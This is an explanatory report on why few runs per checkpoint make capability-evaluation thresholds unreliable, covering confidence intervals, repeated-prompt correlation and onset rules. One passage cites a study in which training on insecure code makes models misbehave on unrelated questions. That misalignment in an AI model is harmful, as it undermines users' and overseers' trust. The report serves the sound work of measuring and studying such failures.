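# Statistical limits of small-sample threshold estimates in capability evaluations

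## Sweeps, checkpoints and thresholds

A capability evaluation scores an AI model on a set of tasks. Many evaluators then make the tasks harder in one respect, step by step, to find where the model starts to fail. For example, they may put the same question after a 10,000-token document, then after a 20,000-token one, and so on (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read text). The scores form a curve, which evaluators often reduce to a single number, the length up to which the model seems to work. Developers like this number because they can use it directly as a product setting. But evaluators can usually run only five to twenty attempts at each length, so few that very different failure rates can produce the same result.

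This kind of evaluation is a *sweep*, which repeats a test while one condition rises step by step. Each tested value of the condition is a *checkpoint*. In machine learning, the word means a saved state of a model in training, which is a special case of this definition. Each independent trial at a checkpoint, scored as failure or no failure, is a *run*.

### What evaluators sweep

One common condition is context length, the amount of text in front of the model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lowered performance even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and all distractions had been removed, though it tested only five models on four tasks. So the length a model accepts is a poor guide to the length it handles well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used such sweeps to estimate a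 threshold for each model. It fitted a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of input length and read off the length at which accuracy would be 80%. In its data, which end in June 2025, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both accept 200,000 tokens, but the threshold was about 20,000 tokens for o1 and about 126,000 for o3.

Other evaluators sweep task length. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, GPT-5 completed 43.6% of the tasks in the shortest group (up to five steps), 31.4% of those with six to ten steps and 14.1% of the longer ones. Evaluators often summarize such data as a time horizon. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, they fit a curve that predicts success from the time a human needs for the task, choose a success rate, typically 50%, and find the task length at which the curve predicts that rate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers 80%.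 In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches that rate at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Only six of the tasks last eight hours or more.

Longer tasks also fill more of the context, so a sweep over task length can vary context length too. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tried to separate the two effects using software repairs that build on one another. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, the median prompt grew by a factor of 2.3 while the mean score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the prompt growth came early, before much of the decline, so context length alone cannot account for the lower scores.

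A sweep can also cover checkpoints from a training run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They defined the "safe step" as the step of the latest checkpoint with no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with a model trained on secure code.

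### Failure rate, onset and operating point

The *failure rate* at a checkpoint is the share of runs that would fail if testing continued indefinitely. It can't be observed directly, so evaluators estimate it from a count of failures. It also depends on what varies from run to run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an instance, which is one specific task, from a sample, which is one attempt at it. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested chains of logical deductions at eight lengths, with 20 newly generated prompts per length and randomness in the model's answers switched off. Their failure rate is therefore a share of prompts, and they did not measure how consistently a model answers one fixed prompt.

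The *onset* is the value of the swept condition at which the failure rate first exceeds a stated level, and it depends heavily on the level chosen. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites a simple model in which a task has n independent steps and the AI errs on each with probability ε. The chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task with success rate q has about ln(1/q)/ε steps. At an error rate of 1% per step, the AI completes about half of 69-step tasks, about 80% of 22-step tasks, and 99% only of single-step tasks. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, so these numbers are only illustrative, but an onset at 50% does not indicate where failures are rare.

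Someone who wants to use the model has in mind a particular value of the condition, the *operating point*, and a *tolerated failure rate*, the highest rate they will accept. They should fix that rate before the test. Readers can easily confuse onset with operating point when a metric has a reassuring name. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how long models keep to rules given early in a conversation, with 30 trials at most depths. His "Safe Turn Depth" is the turn at which compliance drops through 50%. His estimate for Mistral Large 3 is 10.6 turns, with an interval from 5.0 to 16.7. But that model already broke a ban on bullet points in 27% of trials at turn 5, the shallowest depth he tested, so even that depth is too deep for an operator who tolerates one violation in a hundred.

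The failure rate also does not have to rise along a sweep. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the context of several agents and found that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate roughly halved by 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose. If the failure rate rises and falls, it may cross the stated level several times, and the onset is only the first crossing.

### Why the runs are few

Runs cost money, and those at the far end of a sweep usually cost the most. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, resends its whole history at every step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, let agents work for up to three hours per task, a limit they set for cost reasons. They estimate an average of $48 per task, and $397 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 51% of all spending in the third hour. At the average price, a sweep with eight checkpoints would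 cost about $1,900 with five runs each and about $39,000 with a hundred. At Astra's price the two figures are roughly $16,000 and $318,000. (The estimates use list prices without any discount for resent text, so the real bills may be lower.)

Cost does not always justify a small sample. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid around $10 per run on average and always less than $60, so a hundred runs of one task would cost about $1,000. The total grows when evaluators repeat runs across many tasks and models. Testing one agent on eight common benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 without repetition, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a full repetition of its tests as infeasible because of fees, rate limits and the hours each run takes, and reports three runs on a subset instead. Sample sizes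 can also shrink for longer runs. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), three of the older models have 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens and five each from there to 100 million.

When people have to judge the outputs, time limits how many they can grade more than money does. Experts grading work products for *GDPval* (2025) took over an hour per comparison on average. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) calls expert time "the binding constraint" and uses an automated judge to score hundreds of outputs, while experts grade tens.

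A sweep then divides the remaining runs among its settings. Forty runs at one context length make a modest but useful sample, but spread evenly over eight lengths they leave only five each. *ATLAS* (2026), a long-context benchmark, calls for both a fixed grid of lengths and a small number of test items, so that developers can repeat the whole procedure. This is reasonable for tracking progress from one model version to the next, but of little use to anyone interested in one particular length.

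Five runs are too few because agents behave quite differently from one run to the next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 combinations of settings and tasks five times each and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs.

### Counts, intervals and tests

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the number of failures in n runs follows the *binomial distribution*:

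P(k failures) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. Suppose the failure rate is 20% and the evaluator makes ten runs. Two failures is the most likely result, but it happens only 30% of the time. The same model under the same conditions also has an 11% chance of no failures and a 12% chance of four or more.

A *confidence interval* is a range of rates consistent with an observed count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a 95% interval as the range from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. This does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% probability of being right. In the longest deduction chains that Islam and colleagues tested, two small models gave 19 correct answers out of 20. The Wilson interval, a type that remains usable with few runs, is 76% to 99% accuracy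 for that result, which corresponds to failure rates from 1% to 24%.

A *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed. For example, suppose a model is known to fail 10% of the time on short inputs, and it fails four of ten runs on long ones. If the failure rate were still 10%, four or more failures would occur about 1.3% of the time, so p = 0.013. People often misread this as the probability that the rate is unchanged. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A significant result when nothing has changed is a *false positive*, and this convention allows false positives in up to one in 20 tests where nothing has changed.

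*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real change. In the same example, three failures would not be significant (p = 0.07), so the evaluator raises the alarm at four. Suppose the failure rate on long inputs has tripled to 30%. The power is then only 35%, which is the chance that ten runs show four or more failures. With fifty runs and an alarm at ten failures, the power is 96%. Detecting small differences takes many more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points with 80% power takes about nine passes over a benchmark, and detecting one point takes 36.

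Low power makes "no significant difference" weak evidence of "no difference". Schreiber and Goldstein's safe step depends on a finding of no significant difference. They scored 720 answers per model, so their test could detect much smaller differences than a test with ten runs could, but any degradation too small for it to detect still counts as safe under their definition.

### Three claims that need different evidence

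People who discuss sweeps slide easily between three claims.

The weakest claim is that failure *can* happen at a checkpoint. One correctly scored failure establishes this, however many clean runs follow. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often need only the equivalent claim about success, because success is the worrying outcome in their tests. When Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems. One completed attack would have supported the same wording, and the seven incomplete attempts do not count against it.

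A stronger claim is that failure becomes *more common* along the sweep. Runs at every checkpoint contribute to testing this claim, so no single checkpoint needs many. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and found that the success rate fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest to the longest tasks of each family, with a 95% interval from 29 to 58 points. Even the low end of the interval is a large drop. The result is an association, as the paper notes, because longer tasks may be harder for reasons other than their length. It also doesn't provide a failure rate that a user could rely on for tasks of a particular length.

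Users usually want to know that the failure rate at the operating point is below the tolerated rate. A *certificate* is a statement that it is, at a stated confidence and for a stated population of inputs. Supporting a certificate requires many runs at or very near the operating point, or strong assumptions that carry evidence over from other checkpoints. *EnterpriseVal* calculates that an evaluator needs about 196 scored outputs to resolve a gap of five percentage points in a rate near 85%.

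### An invented example

The following sweep is invented. An evaluator tests a model at eight context lengths, with five runs at each, and counts the failures.

| Context length (tokens) | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 60,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 70,000 | 5 | 3 |
| 80,000 | 5 | 3 |

Most readers will choose 40,000 tokens as the threshold because it is the last checkpoint without a failure. The model fails once at 30,000 but passes all five runs at 40,000, which makes the earlier failure look like an accident. Every checkpoint from 50,000 upwards has at least one failure, and at 70,000 and 80,000 the model fails in more than half of the runs. A developer who has to set a context limit then writes "safe up to 40,000 tokens" in the documentation. This is a claim that failures are rare enough at that length,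 and it rests on five runs.

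## What a handful of runs at one checkpoint can show

In the invented sweep, the model passed all five runs at 40,000 tokens. A model that sometimes fails at that length would often produce the same result. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of five clean runs is (1 − p)^5. That is 59% at a failure rate of 10%, 33% at 20%, 17% at 30% and 3% at 50%.

The clean result also does little to distinguish a good checkpoint from a mediocre one. At a failure rate of 1%, all five runs come out clean 95% of the time, which is only 1.6 times as often as at a failure rate of 10%. If the two rates seemed equally plausible before the test, the clean result raises the probability of the lower one from 50% to about 62%.

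The common formulas for a confidence interval nearly agree when there are thousands of runs, but with only five they differ a great deal, and the best-known one becomes unreliable.

### The textbook interval

Suppose an evaluator makes n runs and observes a share p̂ of failures. Over many repetitions of the experiment, p̂ would vary around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The evaluator doesn't know p. The *Wald interval*, the one in most textbooks, simply puts p̂ in its place:

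p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. With no failures in five runs, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean that five clean runs prove the model never fails. The t-distribution, a common remedy for small samples, doesn't help here because it only replaces 1.96 with a larger number, which is still multiplied by zero.

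All six possible results of five runs produce a defective Wald interval. The interval has no width at zero and five failures, extends below 0% at one and two, and extends above 100% at three and four. For example, one failure gives an interval from −15% to 55%, and three failures give one from 17% to 103%.

Miller (2024) recommended this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when few reports of model scores included error bars. He based it on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. He stated that the formula needs a large number of questions, and the benchmarks in his examples have between 164 and 9,622, so his argument does not cover five runs.

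Many newer benchmarks are much smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed Wald intervals for real models on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions and a mathematics competition of 15. Some of the intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

A zero-width interval is more dangerous than one that extends past 100%, because it looks like a very precise measurement rather than an error. If the true failure rate is 10%, the 95% Wald interval from five runs contains that rate in only 40% of repeated experiments. In 59% of experiments, the model never fails and the interval is a single point at zero.

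### Deriving the Wilson interval

The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, fixes this by using the candidate rate in the standard deviation instead of the observed one. Take any candidate failure rate p₀ and ask whether the observed share is too far from it to be credible. The *score test* measures the distance in units of the standard deviation that p₀ itself implies:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

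The interval consists of all candidate values for which z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Statisticians call this construction "inverting" the test.

For five clean runs, p̂ = 0 and n = 5. Squaring the condition and simplifying gives 5p₀ ≤ 3.84 · (1 − p₀), since 1.96² is about 3.84. So p₀ can be at most 3.84/8.84, or about 43%, and the Wilson interval for 0/5 is 0% to 43%.

For other counts, the same step leads to a quadratic inequality in p₀:

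(n + z²)p₀² − (2np̂ + z²)p₀ + np̂² ≤ 0

Its two roots are the ends of the interval, now with z fixed at 1.96:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For one failure in five, p̂ is 0.2, z²/2n is 0.384 and the denominator is 1.768. The square root is 0.265, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.520. The ends of the interval are therefore (0.584 − 0.520)/1.768 and (0.584 + 0.520)/1.768, or 4% and 62%. For three failures in five, the same calculation gives (0.984 ± 0.576)/1.768, or 23% to 88%.

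Applied to the invented sweep, these intervals overlap heavily. Its eight checkpoints have zero, one, two or three failures each. Two failures in five give an interval from 12% to 77%, so any failure rate between 24% and 43% lies inside all eight intervals. Taken one at a time, the results are all compatible with a model that fails 30% of the time at every length, including 10,000 tokens. (Taken together they are much less compatible with it, but that requires a comparison between checkpoints.)

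A handful of runs is more informative when several of them fail. Three failures in five runs rule out, at the usual confidence level, any failure rate below 23%. If the true rate were 5%, three or more failures would occur in only about 0.1% of five-run experiments. An evaluator who tolerates a 5% failure rate can therefore reject the checkpoint after this result, provided they set that limit before seeing it. Even five runs without a failure would not justify accepting the checkpoint, because they would not rule out failure rates up to 43%.

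The Wilson interval is an approximation, since it uses the normal curve for a count that can take only six values. At a true failure rate of 43%, five clean runs occur 5.8% of the time, although a 95% interval with equal tails should leave only 2.5% on each side. So the upper limit at 0/5 is somewhat too low. The lower limit can also be too high. If the true rate is 3.5%, the interval for one failure in five runs starts just above it, and coverage (the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate) drops to 84%. This error is less harmful to a cautious user, because it makes a good checkpoint look slightly worse than it is.

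### Exact and Bayesian alternatives

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a normal curve. It includes every failure rate at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of failures and the probability of getting at most that number are both at least 2.5%. With no failures in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which is 52% for five runs. The interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. The extra width may be worth accepting for someone who needs a limit that holds in the worst case.

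A Bayesian evaluator starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing which failure rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the number of failures observed. The natural choice is a *beta distribution*, from a two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand and the evaluator sees k failures in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The middle 95% of this distribution is a *credible interval*. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

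| Failures in 5 runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% | 0.4% to 46% |
| 1 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% | 4% to 64% |
| 3 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% | 22% to 88% |

In the last two columns, the upper Clopper-Pearson limit is a quantile of Beta(1 + k, n − k), and the Bayesian limit is the same quantile with one more clean run added. The Bayesian limit for five clean runs therefore equals the Clopper-Pearson limit for six.

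After five clean runs, a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives a 53% probability that the failure rate is above 10% and a 26% probability that it is above 20%. The probability that it is below 1% is only 6%.

With only five runs, these figures depend heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the upper limit for 0/5 from 46% to 38%. An evaluator who already expects a failure rate of around 10% might use the prior Beta(1, 9), which places 97.5% of its probability below 34% before any run. Five clean runs lower that limit to 23%, so the low limit comes mostly from what the evaluator already believed. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout because the information needed for a narrower prior is often missing or unreliable.

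### Zero failures in more runs

For a clean result, the upper Wilson limit simplifies to 3.84/(n + 3.84). The next table sets it beside the other limits.

| Clean runs | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior | Exact one-sided limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% | 52.2% | 45.9% | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 30.8% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 16.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 15% |
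| 50 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3% |

The choice of method affects the upper limit on the failure rate at five runs but makes little difference from fifty runs up. At any sample size, doubling the number of runs roughly halves the limit. Twenty runs without a failure, a large number for one checkpoint of an expensive sweep, are still compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. A hundred runs without a failure are too few to show that the rate is no higher than 1%.

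The last two columns show the *rule of three*, a shortcut for the upper limit after a clean result. It comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before n clean runs become a 5% event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This rule gives a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% error on the upper side, so it is lower than the two-sided limits once n is large. A user who worries only about high failure rates can reasonably use it. At five runs it gives 60%, well above the exact 45%, because p is too large for the approximation. From about twenty runs it is accurate enough for mental arithmetic.

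### How the intervals perform in simulations

Researchers can count how often an interval contains the true success rate in a simulation, because they set that rate themselves. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), and they repeated the simulation with five random seeds. The Wald interval contained the true rate less often than its nominal level at every size. At 100 results, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the nominal level even with few results, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide.

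Zero-width intervals explain much of the shortfall. When the true rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every possible number of successes is equally likely too. With three results, half of the data sets are therefore all successes or all failures, and the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true rate in all of them. With 100 results, only about 2% of data sets are like this, but they still account for most of the gap between 92.5% and 95% coverage.

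Drawing the true rates uniformly favors the Bayesian interval, which uses the same uniform distribution as its prior, so its average coverage is correct by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though the problem faded with more data. The uniform draw also means that only a tenth of the simulated models fail less than 10% of the time, and those are the models that matter to someone looking for a safe operating point.

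Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more extreme cases. The paper accompanies evalstats, a Python package that picks statistical methods for small evaluations automatically. Its simulations use twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, mostly towards the two ends, with 2,000 artificial data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. The averages over all twelve rates, for nominal 95% intervals, look much worse for the Wald interval than those of Bowyer and colleagues:

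| Interval | 15 results | 30 results | 50 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results with replacement. People often recommend it because it makes few assumptions, but it cannot produce a failure that the original sample did not contain. If all five runs are clean, every resample is too, and the interval again has zero width. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for anything under 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores. In the least favourable combination of rate and sample size, the Wilson interval's coverage was 90.8%, against 16.6% for the Wald and bootstrap intervals. The gap was smaller when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results. With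 15 results, the Wald interval covered the benchmark's overall score 84.9% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%.

Two independent sets of simulations thus favour the Wilson interval for a single checkpoint. But the evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 items, so an evaluator who ran the invented sweep through it would get no interval for any checkpoint. Arawjo describes this floor as "loosely informed" by the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power, and by other researchers' trouble with very small sets of human labels. The floor is a rule for a general-purpose tool, and it does not show that the Wilson formula becomes invalid at 14 items. The Wilson interval for 0/5, which runs from 0% to 43%, is still useful, if only because it stops people from concluding that the true rate is 0%.

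The two papers disagree about how to analyze paired data, where the same prompts appear in both conditions, such as ten questions asked after a short document and again after a long one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two conditions. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, an adjusted Wald interval for the difference between the two rates. It adds one imaginary prompt that fails only in the first condition and one that fails only in the second, so the interval always has some width. Suppose all ten questions succeed after the short document and three fail after the long one. The Bonett-Price interval for the increase in the failure rate runs from −9 to 59 percentage points, so the results don't rule out zero change.

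Arawjo's case for it rests on rare bad outcomes. In the worst synthetic scenario its coverage was 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method. Each scenario had only 300 artificial data sets, however, so chance could account for a gap of that size. The false-positive rates, which average over many scenarios, were 1.2% and 2.3%. Both are below the nominal 5%, and the Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often (24% of the time against 20%). Part of the disagreement probably comes from the test data. Bowyer and colleagues generated theirs from the same model that their method assumes, while Arawjo included lopsided cases in which nearly all disagreements go one way. A sweep often produces such cases, because raising the difficulty tends to break prompts that worked before and rarely repairs ones that did not. That is a reason to lean towards Bonett-Price in a sweep, though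 with ten prompts neither method will detect much. (McNemar's test, which Arawjo recommends for the matching p-value, also looks only at prompts on which the conditions disagree.)

### Repeats of one prompt

The intervals for a single checkpoint assume that the runs are independent. This assumption often fails because evaluators write one prompt per checkpoint and run it five times. Suppose that 20% of the prompts a user might send always fail at a given length and the other 80% never do, so the overall failure rate is 20%. Five different prompts chosen at random will all succeed 33% of the time, as the binomial formula predicts. But if the evaluator runs one random prompt five times, all five runs succeed 80% of the time, because they always have the same outcome.

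Five repeats of one prompt give independent evidence about that prompt if the model's answers are random. An operator who will send only that prompt can treat them as five independent runs. Anyone else wants a failure rate over many prompts, and the repeats give overlapping information about that rate.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures the overlap as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0, all prompts are equally hard, and repeating a prompt is as informative as running a new one. At ρ = 1, each prompt always gives the same outcome, as in the extreme example. If the failure rates of individual prompts follow a beta distribution with an average of 20% and ρ = 0.5, one prompt repeated five times produces no failures 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as five different prompts.

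The effect on precision follows from adding up variances. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome, and run each prompt m times. The sum of one prompt's outcomes has m variance terms of σ² each, plus m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Compared with m independent runs, the variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For example, ten prompts run five times each make 50 runs. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 · 0.5 = 3, so the 50 runs are as informative as about 17 independent runs. Repeating the same ten prompts more times adds little, because even unlimited repeats would be no more informative than 10/ρ = 20 independent runs.

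Miller's paper contains the same result in another form. He considers questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He warns that treating repeated answers as independent gives a wrong standard error. He also thinks evaluators should not switch off the randomness to get steadier results. In one of his examples, doing so removes the variation between repeats but triples the variation between questions, so ρ becomes 1 and repeats after the first add no information.

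In practice, ρ is often high. Arawjo ran six mostly small models five times each on question-answering benchmarks and found a median ρ of about 0.75. At that value, the 50 runs are worth 12.5 independent runs, and five runs of a single prompt are worth 1.25. Agents may vary more from one run to the next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* attributes 54% of variance to repeated runs, which would put ρ near 0.46.

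New prompts can overlap too if they share a source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems built from templates, each with many variants that differ in their details. One small model answered samples of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score across samples was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template samples, an ordinary 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

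Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate pilot. This gives a design effect of 7.7, which implies a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. The measured standard deviation was about 3.5 times as large, partly because the comparison sample drew so many templates from a limited pool that its results varied unusually little. Sharing a source matters much less for software tasks from the same code repository, where ρ was only about 0.04.

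An evaluator who has already repeated prompts can correct for the dependence between repeats in several ways. Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci*, which describes another Python package, that the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas need independent scores. For repeated answers, the package uses a bootstrap that resamples each prompt together with all its repeats. This works with many prompts but not with few. In Qiu's tests, a similar bootstrap over repositories had 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group of questions. It was the only method with correct coverage at all their sample sizes, although they again generated the data from the model's own assumptions.

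Qiu's own correction is simpler. It multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ taken from earlier data, and it brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples of mathematics problems. The correction doesn't work when there are no failures, because the ordinary interval then has zero width and multiplying it still gives zero. A rough substitute is to put the reduced number of runs into the Wilson formula. Fifty runs without failures from fifty prompts give an upper limit of 7%. Fifty such runs from ten prompts, with ρ = 0.5, count as 17 and give an upper limit of 19%. The value of ρ has to come from other data, such as a pilot or a checkpoint where the model sometimes fails, because runs without failures have no variation from which to estimate it.

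## Why rules for locating the onset give unstable answers

To report a threshold from a sweep, an evaluator has to pick one checkpoint from a series of uncertain results, and needs a rule for doing so. Suppose the developer in the invented example tolerates a failure rate of 10%. Four simple rules for finding the onset all sound reasonable, but they give three different answers:

| Rule | Onset (tokens) |
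|---|---|
| First observed failure rate above 10% | 30,000 |
| First checkpoint after the last clean one | 50,000 |
| First Wilson lower limit above 10% | 50,000 |
| First Clopper-Pearson lower limit above 10% | 70,000 |

With five runs, one failure gives an observed rate of 20%, so the first rule places the onset at the first failure. The Wilson lower limit first exceeds 10% at two failures, where it is 12%, and the Clopper-Pearson lower limit does so at three, where it is 15%.

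The agreement at 50,000 tokens is an accident. If the one failed run at 60,000 had succeeded, the second rule would have given an onset of 70,000 and the third rule's answer would not have changed. The first rule would have given 50,000 if the one failed run at 30,000 had succeeded. A single run out of forty can therefore shift the reported onset by 20,000 tokens.

It isn't even clear that the failure rate changes between 40,000 and 50,000 tokens. The ten runs at these two checkpoints include two failures, both at 50,000. If the failure rates were equal, any pair of the ten runs would be equally likely to be the two that failed. Since 10 of the 45 possible pairs lie entirely at 50,000, both failures would occur there by chance 22% of the time. *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) describes the same mistake in neuroscience, where researchers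 estimate when a brain response starts. An onset is a sustained lack of an effect followed by its sustained presence, and testing one point at a time doesn't compare the two.

Some evaluators also stop the sweep once their rule has found an onset. Islam and colleagues did so for most of their models, stopping at the first value where accuracy over 20 trials fell below 95%. In the invented sweep, stopping at the first observed rate above 10% would end the test at 30,000 tokens. The evaluator would miss the clean result at 40,000 and the much stronger evidence of failure at 70,000 and 80,000.

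### False onsets

A rule can find an onset where the model's behaviour does not change at all. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% at every context length, half of what the developer tolerates. The sweep has eight checkpoints with five independent runs each, and the chance of at least one failure somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(8 · 5) = 1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

Most such sweeps therefore have a "first failure", and one failure in five runs is an observed rate of 20%, which is above the 10% threshold. The reported onset falls at 10,000 tokens in 23% of sweeps, at 20,000 in 18% and at 30,000 in 14%, with the rest spread over the longer lengths. Readers who see the first failure at 50,000 tokens will easily believe that the model copes with shorter documents and struggles with longer ones, although length made no difference.

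The first-failure rule places the onset earlier when each checkpoint gets more runs, even if the model is unchanged. With 20 runs per checkpoint, the first failure is at 10,000 tokens in 64% of sweeps and at 10,000 or 20,000 in 87%, and the median position moves from 30,000 tokens to 10,000. The rule therefore partly measures the number of runs, and a model that gets more runs will tend to look worse than an equally reliable one that gets fewer. The bias can also appear within a single sweep. If an evaluator makes 15 runs at each of the shorter, cheaper checkpoints and five at each of the longer ones, a constant failure rate of 5% produces at least one failure 54% of the time at a shorter checkpoint but only 23% at a longer one, which makes the far end of the sweep look safer.

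A rule that reports an onset when the observed failure rate exceeds a 10% limit becomes more reliable with more runs, because one failure in 20 is no longer enough to trigger it. With the same constant true rate of 5%, it reports a false onset in 47% of sweeps with 20 runs per checkpoint and in 9% with 100. But it improves only because the true rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the observed rate exceeds the limit nearly half of the time at each checkpoint even with 100 runs, and almost every sweep has a false onset.

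Mallik, Sen and colleagues (2011), in *Threshold estimation based on a p-value framework in dose-response and regression settings*, make this point more generally for curves that stay at a baseline up to some dose and then rise above it. The first dose at which the estimated curve exceeds the baseline is not a *consistent* estimate of the threshold, meaning that it does not converge to the true value even with unlimited data. The usual fix is to require the estimated curve to exceed the baseline by a margin that shrinks as the data grow. With five runs, that margin would have to be large, because at a true rate of 10% the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 · 0.9/5), or about 13 percentage points, which is more than the tolerated rate.

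The rules based on interval limits include such a margin, but each interval controls the error at only one checkpoint, and a sweep has eight checkpoints. At a constant failure rate of 10%, two or more failures in five runs happen 8% of the time at any one checkpoint, so the Wilson rule reports a false onset in 49% of sweeps. The Clopper-Pearson rule does so in 7%.

### Missed and late onsets

Strict rules avoid false onsets but can miss real ones. If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 trials across four consecutive checkpoints, half of the sweep, is 0.9^20, or 12%. Even at 15%, well above the tolerated rate, the chance is 4%.

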